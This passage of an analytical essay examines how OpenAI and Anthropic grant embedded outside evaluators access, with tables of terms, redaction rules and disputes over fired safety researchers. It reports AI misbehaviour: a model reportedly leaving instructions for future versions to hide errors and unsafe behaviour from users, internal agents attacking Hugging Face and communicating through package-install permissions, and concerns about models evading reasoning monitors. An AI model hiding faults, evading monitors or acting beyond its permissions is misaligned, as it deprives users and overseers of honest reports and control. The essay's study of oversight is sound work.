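| Duration | Four months, team of six | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Scope | Four claims about models subverting their developer | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably another review of its monitoring | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and improving alignment |
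| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, with related code, training data, test results and monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff approval | — | — | OpenAI approves each embedded person | — |
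| Payment | General policy: a market fee that does not depend on the outcome | General policy: no fee, but free use of models | No fee, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Contact with employees | Those OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
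| Publication | Two reports | — | One report, without results on internal-only models | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Escalation | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | — |

METR has one of the better scopes. OpenAI chose the training run, but the criterion "largest" leaves little room for picking a clean one, and METR can set its own priorities within the run. However, OpenAI says only that it "intends" to conduct the two assessments, and its agreement on the second is preliminary. According to a footnote to the announcement, quoted by Mother Jones, the work will be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a comprehensive study of the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause.

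Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to verification. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to make the models safer. The Frontier Model Forum would call this supplementation. Zvi says it looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that has discussed a sale on that scale with OpenAI is not an ideal judge of OpenAI's models, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

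One condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter is that developers embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where their conclusions differ. OpenAI partly meets this condition by engaging four organisations, but they mostly have separate tasks, so they may have little to disagree about. Readers could better judge how far a conclusion depends on who reached it if two teams assessed the same claim from the same records.

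### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains as attempts by a model to get around the mechanisms that keep it and later versions under human control. According to the announcement that Zvi quotes, the claims are:

1. OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion or otherwise encourage it.
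2. Models do not attempt subversion even under demanding tests and red teaming.
3. No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
4. If a model planned subversion, a monitor could detect it from the model's reasoning.

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. The first report will cover training incentives, and the second will cover the other three claims.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning, clean test results and a clean record of internal use are much weaker evidence. Apollo should therefore be especially cautious about the third claim if it cannot confirm the fourth.

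There is already some reason to doubt the first claim. According to UA.News, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so readers will need to know whether these include Sol's training, because a favourable conclusion about another model would not settle the question.

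OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it could be unfavourable. Apollo may find that promise hard to check, since it will not have seen what OpenAI withheld, and a damaging record can also contain a trade secret.

Apollo also works under an attestation rule. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

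Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish. If it cannot see those records, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it affects the conclusions. Milgrom's argument implies that readers should be suspicious of the refusal, but they would not know whether it concerned a weekend without monitoring or a disputed detail about a meeting.

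The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But Apollo could give OpenAI a fixed time to respond and publish the response beside the finding. OpenAI could then correct errors without deciding whether readers hear about the problem.

The restrictions on contact make this harder. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The engineer in the example would therefore have to be on the list already or let OpenAI know about the conversation in advance. People with the most damaging information are probably the least willing to tell OpenAI first.

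### Transluce and internal-only models

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the ban, since competitors could learn from the results what it is about to release. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator that had found a warning sign in that model in June could not have published it.

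Some of OpenAI's directors would have learned of it. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions to it. This is valuable if the committee acts. But the public will learn nothing about internal-only models from a clean Transluce report, just as if those models had been outside the scope.

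Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI will decide each request. The final report will list Transluce's requests and OpenAI's decisions, and explain how those decisions affected the conclusions, so readers will see some of the limits on the evidence. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

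The agreements are shorter and cover less than GovAI recommends. GovAI calls for continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalation. It also recommends that assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's evaluators have tasks on monitoring and alignment, but none of the tasks OpenAI announced is mainly about controls and permissions. Permissions mattered in the July attack, when ordinary permission to install software packages was enough to let the agents communicate.

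### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. The company says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's Faculty will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

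For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justified this by the "importance and urgency" of the work and said that in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic therefore accepts the main objection to developers paying their own evaluators.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share comes to about $200 million a year, four times the maximum contribution from any one company under Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund. The two figures may not cover the same things, since "capacity" could include staff and software that Anthropic would want anyway, but they suggest that Anthropic could afford to contribute to a pooled fund. Accenture's planned investment also gives it a reason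 beyond its fee to continue working with Anthropic.

In September, Anthropic was still in talks with METR, on the basis that METR would use its own money. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted content. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages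 its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

CNA says that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, while UA.News says that Anthropic may redact these from reports. The difference is important because an evaluator can take account of information it isn't allowed to publish, as long as it has seen it.

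Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which CNA describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but redactions that the evaluator may challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

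SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. CNA does not say which tier Faculty is in, but it reports that all of Anthropic's partnerships except METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The evaluator that Anthropic pays therefore seems to have less freedom to publish than METR, which covers its own costs.

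These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be transparent about redactions and limits on access.

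Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. Because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, a mistake in its methods could affect the assessments of both companies at once.

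### What the first reports could include

METR published the first result from inside Anthropic on 5 November, an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research there. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

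According to the notice at the top of the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had described narrower redactions, although this assessment may have had separate terms. Information that could help a competitor also doesn't fit easily under customer data or legal advice. It might include model architecture, but that would probably not account for most of METR's best evidence.

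The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the material.

METR has taken part in three assessments based on inside access, under different redaction rules. The earliest was the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, in which METR and Redwood found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has repaired them, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

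| Assessment | What the company could redact | What the evaluators could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Sensitive information in a public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Hugging Face attack, August | Any non-public information | Whether important information was missing |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

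The evaluators gradually gained more freedom to tell readers what their reports left out. But METR's report from Anthropic, where it had employee-like access, omitted far more of the important evidence than the Hugging Face report. This may be a general problem with embedded evaluation, because deeper access improves an evaluator's chance of finding a breach, but more of what it sees will be secret, so outsiders may have to take more of its report on trust.

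No results from OpenAI's November agreements appear to have come out by the end of that month. Transluce's work was not due to start until December, and Apollo had not announced a start date.

### Is this employee-level access?

Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's, but many researchers say OpenAI's agreements do not provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She considers these interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also said none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

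Mother Jones objects that OpenAI decides much of what the evaluators may investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its publisher, the Center for Investigative Reporting, has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest in criticizing the company. But Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees with the magazine's main point and describes its own access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

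Apollo's terms also fall short of what it wanted. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for access equivalent to an employee's. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo wants this to include all useful data, logs and documents, even if the developer tries to hide something unfavourable. For example, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, says an outsider would need the training records to find out whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

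OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

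Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "employee-like access", which is vague because employees can't open every file either, and an engineer on one team may know little about another team's work. Anthropic's version is easier to check because it compares METR's access with that of the company's own risk assessment teams. An outsider could ask what those teams can open and whether METR can open the same things.

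Even on a generous reading, OpenAI's terms do not match the promise. A new employee can normally talk to colleagues without getting the company's approval for each one, and can read at least some internal messages. In its reported answers, OpenAI does not claim that the terms are equivalent. The lack of standards explains why the company might start cautiously, but it also had no standards when Altman made the promise in September.

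Zvi thinks it is plausible that OpenAI is still meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for an independent external evaluator but does not specify employee-level access. He is pleased that OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to, but he suspects it is retreating from Altman's stronger promise, because the announcement mentions only the accord. The fuller assessment planned with Transluce for 2027 will help show whether he is right.

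OpenAI also has a legal reason to want to know what its staff tell outsiders. ITPro reports that California sued the company shortly before the announcement, citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit makes the attestation rule easier to understand, but it also gives OpenAI another reason not to confirm an embarrassing fact.

### Three dismissals

People already disagreed about who may talk to evaluators. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

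Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

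Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be dismissed next. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking openly.

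OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the three were not fired for raising safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

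Outsiders cannot settle the matter on this evidence. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The former employees' account is also incomplete if, as OpenAI maintains, there was misconduct that their letter does not mention. Both sides may be partly right, and an employee who was helping investigators may have gone further than company policy allowed.

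Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November. The dismissals may still make employees more cautious. The Hugging Face investigators relied on nine researchers who answered their questions and explained how OpenAI had put the data together. An employee who remembers what happened to Korbak might answer only the exact question asked, without mentioning that the investigators are looking at the wrong records.

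OpenAI's list of approved employees could reassure the people on it that the company wants them to talk. But Korbak had OpenAI's approval to speak to METR, and by his account the company dismissed him over how he did so. Employees therefore also need written rules about what they may tell an evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure. OpenAI and its evaluators could publish those rules with the other terms, along with a promise that nobody will lose their job for following them.
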